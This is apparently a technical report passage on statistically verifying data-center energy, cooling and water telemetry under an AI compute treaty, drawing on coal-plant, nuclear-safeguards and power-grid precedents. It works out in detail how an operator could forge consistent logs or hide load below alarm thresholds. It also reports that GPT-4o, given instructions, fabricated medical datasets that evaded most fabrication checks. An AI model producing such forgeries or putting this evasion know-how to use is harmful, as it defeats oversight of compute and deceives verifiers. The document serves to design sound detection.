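The closest precedent for data-center telemetry may be the monitors that Chinese coal plants run on their own chimneys. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, studied 256 plants around July 2014, when the sulfur dioxide limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic meter in most places and to 50 in the most polluted and populous regions. They compared the monitor readings with NASA satellite readings for the area within 35 kilometers of each plant, using only 35 plants that were the main source of sulfur dioxide in their area.

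| Region | Change in the plants' monitors | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|
| New limit of 200 | −28% | −19% |
| New limit of 50 | −40% | No change |

Where the limit was looser, the two sources roughly agreed. If the same ratio had applied under the strict limit, the satellite readings would have fallen by about 28 percent, more than three standard errors from what the satellite recorded. As a check, the researchers repeated the main analysis with a false deadline of July 2015 and found no significant change in the satellite data.

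Karplus and colleagues consider falsification plausible but not proven. A plant could instead have moved production to boilers without monitors, which would make the total wrong even though every reading was accurate. A data center could similarly move work to an unmetered hall. The researchers also looked for increased pollution from other factories nearby and found no sign of it. In the strict regions, plants sometimes stopped reporting, for 19 days on average, citing faulty pollution controls, and their reported compliance improved substantially afterward. But even after the deadline, these plants reported breaking the limit about half the time, so any falsification was far from complete.

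Inspections have since confirmed that such tampering was common. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that officials checked 8,500 businesses in 18 cities and found that more than 3,100 had altered their real-time pollution data. The businesses weren't a random national sample, so these figures don't give a national rate.

### Data generated by AI

Statistical checks have also exposed fabricated data generated by a language model. In 2023 a group of eye surgeons used GPT-4 to fabricate a clinical trial, to show how easy it was. The fake data showed better results for one of two operations, although Pesquisa FAPESP notes that a real trial of 77 people had found similar results for both. At the request of *Nature*, biostatisticians Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu examined the data and found names that didn't match the patients' sex, too many ages ending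 in 7 or 8, and no correlation between measurements taken before and after surgery.

Part of the same group then tried to remove such flaws. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o produce 12 false datasets, and 103 of 304 checks on them found signs of fabrication. Next, they gave a customized version of GPT-4o detailed instructions for avoiding detection. Only 14 of 304 checks (4.6 percent) on its 12 datasets found signs of fabrication, and four of the datasets passed as authentic. Genuine data would fail about as often if each check had a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

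These were tables of patients, where row order hardly matters. A year of telemetry has many more relationships to get right, but a forger can also run the tests described here and correct the log until it passes. Coding agents now make this much easier than it was with GPT-4o. Without published trials on forged data-center logs, a verifier could create its own forgeries from logs recorded while inspectors watched and check which tests still catch them. It should use several forgery programs and keep some out of the detector's training data, because a detector may learn one program's quirks and miss forgeries from another.

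## Combining tests and controlling false alarms

A verifier who ran every check described so far would get dozens of results per site, and a few would look bad by chance even at an honest site. The verifier has to combine all the results into one decision about whether to question the operator. A verifier who does this carelessly can count the same error several times or flag far more honest sites than dishonest ones.

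### Combining residuals

The simplest method is to divide each residual by its standard deviation, square the results and add them up. If the records are genuine and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the total follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each residual. With two residuals, the total then exceeds 9.21 1 percent of the time. Two residuals of 2.2 standard deviations give a total of 9.7, which raises an alarm even though neither residual alone would cross the usual threshold of 2.6.

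But the errors are often not independent. The heat check and the water check both start from the claimed IT load. Suppose that figure comes from the chips' own power readings, and that all the readings share an error of 5 percent. At the 100-megawatt site, the coolant measurements add an error of 2.8 megawatts and the water measurements add 6.3. The two residuals then have standard deviations of 5.73 and 8.04 megawatts, and their correlation is the shared variance divided by the product of the two:

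correlation = 5² ÷ (5.73 × 8.04) = 0.54

To allow for this, the verifier stacks the residuals into a vector r, puts their variances and covariances into a matrix Σ, and calculates

combined score = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

For two residuals z₁ and z₂, measured in standard deviations, with correlation ρ, this becomes

combined score = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

| Residuals | Score ignoring the shared error | Correct score | Chance of a score this high in genuine records |
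|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and water both 2.2 standard deviations above the claim | 9.7 | 6.3 | 4.3% |
| Heat 2.2 above the claim, water 2.2 below | 9.7 | 21.2 | About 1 in 40,000 |

One bad power reading could push both residuals in the same direction but not in opposite directions, so two residuals that point the same way are weaker evidence than they appear.

A verifier who ignored the correlation would flag about 1.8 percent of genuine records instead of 1 percent. The excess grows with the number of checks. In the extreme case, where ten checks share a single error and have no other errors, the false-alarm rate would be 13 percent.

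Some false reports are easier to detect with the highest individual score than with a combined score. In *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*, Burr, Hamada and colleagues (2015) simulated a plant that reprocesses used nuclear fuel. They kept a running score for each of 14 series of daily residuals, 13 for individual vessels and one for the whole plant. An alarm based on the highest score was better at detecting a loss from one place, and an alarm based on the average was better at detecting a loss spread across the plant. An operator could likewise hide 5 megawatts in one hall or a little in every hall, so a verifier may want both rules.

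### The cumulative-sum test

An operator can also keep each day's lie too small to cross a daily threshold. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, carries the excess over from one day to the next:

running total = max(0, yesterday's total + today's residual − allowance)

The residual is measured in standard deviations and is positive when the site seems to use more power than the operator claims. The allowance, usually 0.5, stops ordinary fluctuations from adding up. Because the total never falls below zero, an operator can't use negative residuals from honest months to offset positive ones later.

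Suppose the daily residual has a standard deviation of 3 megawatts and the operator starts hiding 3 megawatts on day 5:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.4 | −0.9 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 5.8 |

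No single day comes close to 2.6, but the total passes a threshold of 5 on day 13. With that threshold, an honest site would have a false alarm about once every 930 days, and the test would detect a lie of this size in about ten days on average. A test that judged each day separately, with the same false-alarm rate, would take about 52 days.

*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) gives a procedure for setting the threshold from the false-alarm rate an engineer can tolerate. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) notes that the test's designer also has to guess what the data will look like after cheating begins. An allowance of 0.5 suits a falsification of about one standard deviation, and the test takes much longer to detect a smaller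 one.

CUSUM accumulates calibration errors just as it accumulates errors from fabricated data. If a flow meter at an honest site makes the heat figure 2 megawatts too high, the total will cross the threshold in about three weeks. The verifier therefore has to measure residuals from the site's own baseline, as in the heat check.

The test also assumes that each day's residual is independent of the last. If successive residuals have a correlation of 0.8, the verifier can remove it:

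new residual = (today's residual − 0.8 × yesterday's) ÷ 0.6

This restores the correct false-alarm rate, but it shrinks a constant false offset of one standard deviation to a third of a standard deviation. To detect it, the verifier would have to lower the allowance and wait longer.

### Many tests and few cheats

Suppose a verifier runs 20 tests a day at each of 200 sites, and each test has a false-alarm rate of only 0.1 percent:

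200 × 20 × 365 × 0.001 = 1,460 false alarms a year

Even if every operator is honest, the tests would raise four false alarms a day across all sites, an average of 7.3 per site each year. If the tests are independent, only about one honest site in 1,500 would have none in a year, so a record with no alarms would also be odd. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes a detector that estimates its own alarm rate and sets bounds on how far that rate should stray from the expected value.

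The share of flagged sites that are cheating depends on how common cheating is. Suppose 1 percent of sites cheat, and a yearly test detects 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of honest sites. Out of 10,000 sites, the test would flag 90 of the 100 cheating sites and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged sites, or about 15 percent, would be cheating.

A stricter threshold raises this share but misses more cheats. If the test's errors follow a bell curve and all the lies are the same size, the trade-off is:

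| False-alarm rate | Cheats flagged | Honest sites flagged | Share of flagged sites that cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 73 | 99 | 42% |
| 0.1% | 44 | 10 | 81% |

Adding a second, independent test works better than using a stricter threshold. If the verifier keeps the 5 percent threshold and applies a second test of the same quality to the 585 flagged sites, it will flag about 81 cheats and 25 honest sites. Cheats then make up 77 percent of the sites flagged by both tests, and the verifier catches nearly twice as many as with the strictest threshold in the table. The second test has to use different instruments, because repeating the first one with the same faulty meter would flag the same honest sites again.

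The verifier can also set a yearly limit on false alarms and divide it among the tests, a method called the Bonferroni correction. At 20 tests a day, a site faces 7,300 a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm at that site below 5 percent, each test could have a false-alarm rate of 0.05 ÷ 7,300, or about 7 in a million. This stricter rate raises the threshold from 3.3 to 4.5 standard deviations, and the chance that a single test detects a lie of 4 standard deviations falls from 76 to 31 percent.

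The correction is stricter than necessary when tests overlap. Burr and colleagues also aim for a 5 percent chance of a false alarm per year, but they set the thresholds by simulating all the tests together, which takes the overlap into account. Across 200 honest sites, a 5 percent limit per site would mean about ten false alarms a year.

A less strict alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of flags that are false. The verifier sorts a day's 4,000 results by p-value, the chance of a result at least that extreme in genuine records. It then finds the last result in the list that satisfies

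p-value ≤ (position in the list ÷ 4,000) × accepted share

and flags everything up to that point. With an accepted share of 10 percent, a lone result needs a p-value of 0.000025, but ten results can all pass at 0.00025. This suits a first screening, where a false flag costs only a question to the operator.

### Calibrating on honest records

All these thresholds depend on knowing how much genuine residuals vary, and estimates from a short period of honest data can be badly wrong. Nuclear inspectors face this problem when they compare their own measurements with an operator's. They set alarm limits from the differences found at earlier inspections, assuming that the operator did not falsify those records. In *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, Burr, Bonner and colleagues consider a case with three earlier inspections and ten pairs of measurements from each. A limit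 intended to give a false-alarm rate of 5 percent would have only a 0.38 probability of keeping the actual rate at or below 5 percent.

One recommended method is to use tolerance intervals, which widen the limit to allow for uncertainty in the estimated variation. If a verifier knew the true standard deviation, a one-sided limit of 1.65 standard deviations would give a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If the verifier instead estimates it from ten independent readings, the limit must be 3.74 estimated standard deviations to give 99 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 5 percent. With 30 readings, the limit falls to 2.52. A longer calibration period therefore lets the verifier detect smaller fabrications without falsely accusing more operators.

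The operator has an incentive to make its records erratic during calibration, because more variable residuals raise the detection threshold. It could change pump settings at odd times or let a sensor drift. At the 100-megawatt site, the heat check normally has a threshold of 7.3 megawatts and would detect a 10-megawatt falsification 83 percent of the time. If the operator made the residuals vary 50 percent more during calibration and then ran the plant normally, the threshold would rise to 10.9 megawatts and the detection rate would fall to 37 percent. The operator could also cheat throughout the calibration period, which would make cheating part of the baseline, much as training hidden in the reference recordings left Kimpson's power monitor unable to detect it.

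Inspectors can limit this by choosing the dates themselves and comparing the variation with variation at similar sites. They should be reluctant to delete odd readings from the baseline. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) warns in its safeguards glossary that discarding unexplained outliers can make the normal variation look too small. Normal readings would then trigger false alarms later.

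### How nuclear inspectors account for missing material

Nuclear inspectors have the longest experience with this kind of test. For each part of a plant, they calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 250, ships 240 and finds 108 at the end. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kilograms. If each of the four figures has an independent error of 0.5 percent, the errors combine to a standard deviation of 1.9 kilograms, so 2 kilograms could easily be measurement error. Before running the test, the IAEA chooses a false-alarm rate, generally a small one such as 1 percent, and sets the limit for MUF accordingly, typically at two or three standard deviations.

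Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero where a plant handles countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, because inspectors can count them without error. Chips are also countable, but energy, heat and water have to be measured, like plutonium in solution, so even an honest operator's books never balance perfectly.

The agency's goals specify an amount and a time. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for most plutonium. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of that much whether an operator removes it all at once or gradually over an accounting period. AI has no agreed equivalent, but a treaty could derive one from the size of a prohibited training run. At 50 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s would need about 234 days to perform 10^26 operations, and their servers would draw up to 13 megawatts. With 100,000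 chips, the run would take 23 days and draw up to 130 megawatts. The verifier would therefore need one test for a small load lasting months and another for a large load lasting weeks.

Material accounting can miss large losses at a large plant. The 2015 paper by Burr and colleagues considers a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 0.3 percent, or 24 kilograms. For a 95 percent chance of detection with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the loss has to be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 79 kilograms (the paper prints 92), which is almost ten significant quantities. Similarly, with a 2.8 percent error, the smallest discrepancy the heat check can reliably detect is about 9 megawatts at a 100-megawatt data center and 92 megawatts at a one-gigawatt campus, so a training run of a given size is easier to hide at a larger site.

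An operator could also falsify the accounts. If it removes 8 kilograms but still reports the old closing inventory, MUF stays at zero. To catch this, inspectors measure a random sample of containers and project the differences onto the whole group:

D = (containers in the group ÷ containers measured) × sum of (operator's value − inspector's value)

The inspectors then combine the D values with the same signs as in the MUF equation, so an overstated closing inventory counts as negative. Subtracting the combined D from MUF gives their own estimate of the missing material, here 0 − (−8) = 8 kilograms.

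A data-center verifier could estimate hidden load by metering a sample of racks. If inspectors put their own meters on 50 of a site's 1,000 racks and find that the operator's readings are 4 kilowatts too low on average, the estimated hidden load for the whole site is 4 megawatts. If the differences have a standard deviation of 10 kilowatts across racks, the standard error of that estimate is 1.4 megawatts, so the estimate is 2.8 standard errors from zero.

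The IAEA also has a formula for how many items to sample:

sample size = items × [1 − (accepted chance of missing)^(1 ÷ falsified items)]

If the operator hid 5 megawatts by listing 50 busy 100-kilowatt racks as switched off, inspectors would have to check 46 of the 1,000 racks for a 90 percent chance of including at least one of the 50. For the agency's lower common levels of 50 and 20 percent, they would have to check 14 and 5 racks, respectively. If the operator instead spread the 5 megawatts evenly over all 1,000 racks, every reading would be false, but by only 5 kilowatts, so inspectors would need more accurate meters to detect it.

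Unverified entries are another weakness. The agency calls entries such as measured waste "MUF tuners", since an operator can adjust them to make the totals balance. A data-center operator could adjust the figures for electrical losses and blowdown in the same way.

Nuclear plants also produce detailed operating data, including tank levels and temperatures. In 2015 Burr and colleagues noted that international inspectors had no way yet to authenticate such data when the operator supplies it. For some fuel plants, the IAEA has operators frequently report their activities to a secure electronic mailbox, then sends inspectors at short notice on random dates, so the operator has to commit to its figures before it knows whether anyone will check them. The same arrangement would suit rack-level power logs.

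### From an alarm to an inspection

An alarm means that the records are unlikely under the verifier's model of an honest site. It does not give the probability that the operator is cheating, as the 15 percent figure above illustrates. Election researchers treat unusual vote counts as leads because honest elections can produce them too. Just as investigators need ballots, witnesses or a recount to show election fraud, a data-center verifier needs evidence from meters, chips and staff.

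The IAEA distinguishes a discrepancy, such as two records that disagree, from an anomaly, which might result from diversion or prevent the agency from reaching a conclusion. Possible anomalies include a large unexplained inventory difference, refused access, substandard measurements and signs of tampering with the agency's equipment. If the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections are inadequate, the agency may seek a special inspection.

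Baker and colleagues propose a similar series of steps for ambiguous findings about AI. Applied to telemetry, it might look like this:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| One residual crosses its threshold | Ask for the raw readings, calibration records and maintenance log |
| The residual persists, or an independent check agrees | Get the utility's data, test the meters and sample more racks |
| The operator's explanation fails, or it withholds raw data | Visit at short notice with the verifier's own meters |
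| Inspectors find tampering or a large unexplained load | Examine code and workloads directly; in extreme cases, demand a shutdown during the investigation |

The early steps should be routine and place little burden on operators, since most of those who face them will be honest. If raw readings resolved 95 percent of the 1,460 yearly alarms, 73 would remain, or about one every five days. Baker and colleagues suggest a standing commission of experts from both sides to handle such questions, as some arms-control agreements have had. They also note that a focused investigation takes up the operator's time and money, which gives the operator a reason to keep its meters calibrated and its logs in order.

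Examining code could expose trade secrets, and a shutdown could be very expensive, so the verifier should require much stronger evidence for either. However, if it always waited for proof, an operator could commit a series of small violations that each remained ambiguous. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the parties could impose part of a penalty, or the full penalty with some probability, when the evidence is inconclusive. Some honest operators would then be penalized for faulty sensors, so the parties would have to agree on the false-alarm rate before the penalties.

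## Forged records that obey the physics

Every test so far looks for contradictions, so an operator that knows the tests can try to submit records without any. Researchers who study attacks on electricity grids have worked out much of what such an operator could falsify without being detected. Grid controllers receive thousands of meter readings that must obey circuit laws, and use residuals to find bad readings.

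### Changes that leave the residual untouched

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, start from the standard model of these readings:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown quantities that determine them, H is a table of coefficients that describes the network, and e is measurement noise. The controller calculates the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings and raises an alarm if the residual, z − Hx̂, is too large.

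Suppose an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any list of n numbers. The best estimate then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as before. Hc is the change that the meters would have shown if the real quantities had changed by c, so the false readings fit the model exactly as well as the genuine ones did. This holds however large c is and however precise the meters are.

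An attacker often needs to control only a few meters. Liu and colleagues simulated standard test grids, the largest with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters. In most cases, controlling 10 of those meters was enough to shift one chosen quantity by any chosen amount. When Liu and colleagues picked the meters at random, the attacker needed far more. With 30 percent of the meters, the attacker could make some undetectable change in about 60 percent of trials.

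Liu and colleagues stress that the attacker has to know how the grid is configured, which outsiders usually don't. A data-center operator has the drawings of its own building and controls nearly all the meters, so it is much better placed to forge readings that obey the physics than the attackers in their paper.

### Counting the lies that remain

The 100-megawatt site from the earlier sections shows how many consistent lies there are. Suppose the operator reports six quantities, and the verifier knows four equations that connect them on a mild day:

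- grid power = IT load + cooling power + 8 megawatts of fixed overhead
- coolant heat = IT load
- cooling power = 0.12 × coolant heat
- water intake = water discharge + 35.5 cubic meters a day for each megawatt of coolant heat

Six quantities and four equations leave two free choices. The operator can choose any IT load and any discharge, then calculate the other four figures. Both of these false reports satisfy every equation:

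| Quantity | True value | False report A | False report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT load (MW) | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Cooling power (MW) | 12 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Grid power (MW) | 120 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| Coolant heat (MW) | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Water intake (m³ a day) | 4,730 | 4,020 | 4,730 |
| Water discharge (m³ a day) | 1,180 | 1,180 | 1,890 |

Each independent record can remove one figure that the operator is free to invent. A water bill for 4,730 cubic meters rules out report A but not B. The operator can still claim any IT load if it adjusts the discharge figure to match. A meter on the sewer connection prevents this, because intake minus discharge gives the evaporation, and therefore the heat.

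What the operator can forge depends on which records the verifier has. The utility's revenue meter, which reads 120 megawatts, is enough to fix the IT load at 100 megawatts. The operator can then lie only about water, which the verifier may not care about. An independent coolant meter would confirm the IT load but still let the operator forge the water figures. It would be worth having anyway, in case the operator has run a cable around the revenue meter.

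Liu and colleagues prove more generally that with m readings and n unknown quantities, an attacker who controls at least m − n + 1 readings can always find an undetectable change. In the example that is five of the six readings (6 − 2 + 1), so a single independent record can never rule out every forgery, though it may rule out the one that matters. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting a set of "basic" measurements is both necessary and sufficient to detect such attacks. A basic set is just large enough to determine all the unknown quantities, so here it would contain two well-chosen records.

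Requiring the operator to install more of its own sensors does not help here. Each new thermometer on the coolant loop adds one reported quantity and one equation, so the forger still has two free choices. It has more columns to fill in, but it can report any false IT load that it could have reported before.

### Physically consistent false data in 2026

The proof by Liu and colleagues covers linear equations, but some relations in a data center, such as the heat balance, are not linear. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, studied the full nonlinear equations for alternating-current grids. They also dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the details of the network, and gave the attacker only past readings and the general form of the equations, which is in textbooks.

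They simulated six test grids with 14 to 200 connection points, using real demand patterns from a Pittsburgh utility. Each grid supplied 1,440 sets of readings with 2 percent noise. A neural network learned from these what consistent readings look like and then produced altered ones. Xiao and Weng ran two detectors on the results, the standard chi-square test and a learned detector, each set to flag 5 percent of genuine readings:

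| Size of the change, relative to the main test | Passed the chi-square test | Passed the learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| 1 | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| 3 | 92.4% | 94.6% |

The chi-square test was no better than chance at the main setting, since 95 percent of genuine readings pass it. Even the largest change raised its alarm rate only from 5 to 7.6 percent. Two earlier methods of generating false data, without the physics built in, were caught more often. All the forgery methods did worse with less past data to learn from, but a data-center operator has years of it.

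Small imperfections in forged records can still be detected across many sets of readings. Of 1,000 independent sets of genuine readings, about 50 should fail, give or take 7. At the largest change in the table, 76 of 1,000 forged sets would fail, which is almost four standard deviations too many. At the smallest change, only 30 would fail, which is suspiciously few. The detectors that Xiao and Weng tested judge each set separately, so they could not detect either pattern.

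Success depended on how many meters the attacker controlled here too. In a test on the smallest grid, it declined slowly as Xiao and Weng took meters away, then dropped sharply once the attacker had fewer than a certain number.

### The largest lie a detector misses

If a forger always stays below the alarm threshold, the detection rate is zero for every detector, so it can't be used to compare them. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) propose a different measure in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*. They assume an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold. For each detector, they plot the largest deviation the attacker can cause per unit of time without raising an alarm against the average time between false alarms. A better detector allows a smaller deviation for the same average time between false alarms.

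Researchers tried this on a room-sized water-treatment plant. The attacker falsified a tank's level readings so that the tank would keep filling, and needed an error of more than 0.3 meters to make it overflow. A test that judged each reading separately could prevent a spill only with a threshold so low that it caused many false alarms. A cumulative-sum test prevented it with one false alarm about every 170 minutes. That is too many for a treaty, but the cumulative-sum test's advantage also applies to data-center telemetry.

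Suppose the daily residual at the 100-megawatt site has a standard deviation of 3 megawatts and the verifier accepts one false alarm every 930 days, as in the previous section. A test that judges each day separately then needs a threshold of 3.07 standard deviations, and an operator that can see the residual before reporting can hide almost 9.2 megawatts every day. The cumulative-sum test has an allowance of half a standard deviation, so the operator can hide 1.5 megawatts indefinitely.

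On H100s at 50 percent utilization, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 11 months with 9.2 hidden megawatts and more than five years with 1.5. The cumulative test still leaves some room for cheating, but it may be too little to be useful.

The operator can control the residual precisely only if it knows the verifier's instrument readings. If the residual depends on a meter the operator cannot read, the operator has to choose its false figures without knowing that day's random error, and hiding a constant 1.5 megawatts would raise an alarm after about 38 days on average. A verifier should therefore keep its readings secret for as long as it can. A revenue meter offers less protection because customers can usually read it.

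A falsification smaller than the normal measurement error is easier to hide at a large site, and an operator with many sites can also hide more in total. It could hide 30 megawatts across twenty separate 100-megawatt sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could let many small groups of chips work on one large run.

Pooling the residuals helps against this. If errors at the 20 sites are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 13.4 megawatts, so the hidden 30 megawatts would shift the sum by 2.2 standard deviations every day. A cumulative test on the sum would raise an alarm on the third day. To avoid the alarm, the operator could hide no more than 6.7 megawatts in total across the 20 sites.

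Urbina and colleagues similarly found, using more than 200 gigabytes of network traffic from a large American water utility, that predicting a signal from others that normally move with it constrained an attacker more than predicting it from its own past. This held only if the attacker controlled just one of the signals. A data-center operator controls them all, and Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that someone who controls every sensor and actuator (the pumps, valves and switches) can keep the residual at zero while doing anything with the plant.

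### What simulators make cheap and what stays costly

Good simulators make this kind of control practical. A digital twin that can check a log can also generate one, and the operator's twin will usually be better than the verifier's because the operator can tune it on genuine readings. Often a forger will not need a twin, because it can edit the real log and change only what the equations require. A verifier should therefore assume that a capable operator can make the columns of its log agree with one another.

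A forger will find it harder to match records kept by other people. Weather and mains frequency records are exceptions, and they don't limit the power figures a forger can put in a log.

Electricity, gas and water bills limit what an operator can forge, because it can see them but can't change them without the supplier's help. The hardest records for the operator to match are those it can neither change nor see in time, such as data from the verifier's own recorder at a substation, satellite images, and voltage readings from other customers on the same line. The operator has to guess what these show, and may learn that it guessed wrong only when inspectors arrive.

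*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes secure processors to monitor AI chips, similarly argues for using several independent sources, since an attacker would have to falsify all of them. It describes power readings as a useful cross-check because they are difficult to falsify without physical changes. Sensors that report through the same logger are not independent, because someone who controls the logger can falsify all of their readings.

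The longer a forgery runs, the more likely it also is to contain a visible mistake. Suppose a site has 50 relations that a verifier can check each day, and the forger's software makes a visible mistake in one check out of 10,000. Over six months, the chance of at least one mistake is about 60 percent. A single mistake would look like an ordinary fault, but it would give the verifier a reason to ask for more detail.

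Employees might also expose a forgery. Technicians who replace sensors or read gauges may notice that the official log doesn't match what they saw. Baker and colleagues suggest that interviewers ask employees to check the declarations about their own work. They add that an operator might defeat this by dividing up the work so that few people know enough to spot a false declaration, and by relying on the loyalty of those who do.

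### Comparing the countermeasures

A verifier can respond in four main ways, which differ in what they demand of the operator and in how much they expose:

| Countermeasure | What it requires | What it reveals | What can still get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier-owned meters | Access, seals and repeated visits | Business volume; with fast probes, possibly model secrets | Power that bypasses the meter |
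| Early commitments | Prompt automatic logging and several recipients | Almost nothing until the verifier asks for data | Readings that were false when recorded |
| Unpredictable requests | Stored raw data and short deadlines | Full detail for the chosen periods | Forgeries that are consistent at every level of detail |
| Ordered changes | Brief loss of output and an outside meter | How the plant and its workloads respond | Hidden loads that follow the order |

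Of the four, only **verifier-owned meters** directly remove a free choice from the forger. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting the operator's secrets by copying IAEA practice. Inspectors would read the meters' logs on site under the operator's supervision, and the operator could take apart a random sample of the devices to check for hidden functions.

Even a slow meter reveals a data center's total energy use. *Emission Impossible* (Man, Jaffer et al., 2025), a proposal for verifying the carbon emissions of cloud computing, treats that total as commercially sensitive because it reflects the operator's business volume and profitability.

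Fast probes raise a more serious concern because they might expose the models being run. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the structure and parameters of neural networks from physical signals. They also expect a probe on individual chips to need continuous on-site monitoring. The verifier should therefore use the slowest meter that can do the job.

**Early commitments** stop an operator from adjusting its records after it learns what others have seen. The operator runs each hour's raw readings through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and sends the fingerprint to the verifier within minutes. Changing one digit of the file would produce a completely different fingerprint. If each file includes the previous fingerprint, the operator can't rewrite one hour without changing every later fingerprint.

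The records and fingerprints need little storage. If 5,000 sensors each record an 8-byte value every second, a site produces about 3.5 gigabytes a day, while 24 fingerprints of 32 bytes each take up 768 bytes. A year of the raw data would fit on a 2-terabyte drive, which Baker and colleagues price at $90. The operator should add a secret random number to each file, because otherwise someone could guess a short record by trying every plausible reading until the fingerprint matched.

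*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) develops linked fingerprints for hardware test results and notes that, under the basic scheme, a dishonest operator could keep two complete histories and show a different one to each reader. A second witness that signs the same record prevents this, so every party to a treaty should receive the fingerprints and compare them.

A fingerprint shows when a record existed but not whether it is true. An operator whose software subtracts 20 megawatts as the readings arrive will commit to false data every hour. Commitments are most useful alongside records that the operator can't see before the deadline. Suppose the operator commits at noon to a log showing 80 megawatts. If the verifier's substation recorder shows that the site dropped 100 megawatts during a grid disturbance at 11:40, it is too late for the operator to revise the log.

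In a design by Man and colleagues, the electricity meter signs each reading with a secret key that its manufacturer installed. The data center supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that it did a calculation correctly on the signed readings without revealing them. In principle, a verifier could have an operator prove that its residuals were below the threshold while keeping the power figures private.

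The proof can't show that the meter was wired correctly or that the operator included every meter. Man and colleagues suggest comparing energy data with audited payments to suppliers to catch omissions. They also report that proofs covering many customers and readings quickly become too large to compute in one piece. In a treaty between states, the meter's manufacturer might answer to the government under inspection, so the other side would want to supply or test the meters.

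**Unpredictable requests** build on these commitments. The verifier asks for the raw readings from a few randomly chosen hours and checks them against the fingerprints. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for a data center's network traffic. The verifier holds only hashes and can challenge any of them at any time, without checking them all. If an operator falsified 30 days in a year and the verifier requested 28 random days, the request would have about a 92 percent chance of including at least one falsified day.

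The verifier should choose which data to sample only after the operator has committed to its records, as with the IAEA's mailbox. Baker and colleagues point out that an operator who learns the choice while the work is still running can change the work accordingly. The verifier can also request something outside the database, such as a coolant sample or the memory of a particular sensor, which a forger is less likely to have prepared. Even these requests won't expose a forgery that is consistent down to the individual sensor.

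**Ordered changes** test whether a log describes a plant that is running now. At a random moment, the verifier might tell the operator to cut one hall's power by a quarter for one 15-minute interval on the utility's meter. If the hall really draws 20 megawatts, the site's demand should fall by at least 5 megawatts, almost four times the typical change of 1.3 megawatts between intervals in the earlier example. A log that the operator simulated in advance or copied from another hall would not contain the drop.

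The drop has to appear on a meter outside the operator's control. Otherwise, the operator could calculate the expected response and write it into the log, as Urbina and colleagues' warning about sensors and actuators implies. The operator can also use real equipment to imitate the response. If it has replaced missing chips with heaters, it can turn the heaters down by a quarter, and if it is running hidden computing, it can pause that along with the declared work.

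A small cut in a hall's workload is fairly cheap. A 20-megawatt hall holds about 15,700 H100s, so cutting its work by a quarter for 15 minutes loses about 980 chip-hours, or roughly $2,000 at the $2 per chip-hour that Baker and colleagues assume. The cut may also reveal whether the hall is serving customers who would notice a delay, so the operator would want the right to postpone some of the ordered cuts.

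Stopping the whole site for the same interval would cost about $39,000 and require time to restart, but it would be a stronger test. With every declared server idle, the 100-megawatt site should draw about 16 megawatts, including cooling and fixed overhead. If the revenue meter shows 25 megawatts, the operator has to explain what is using the other 9.
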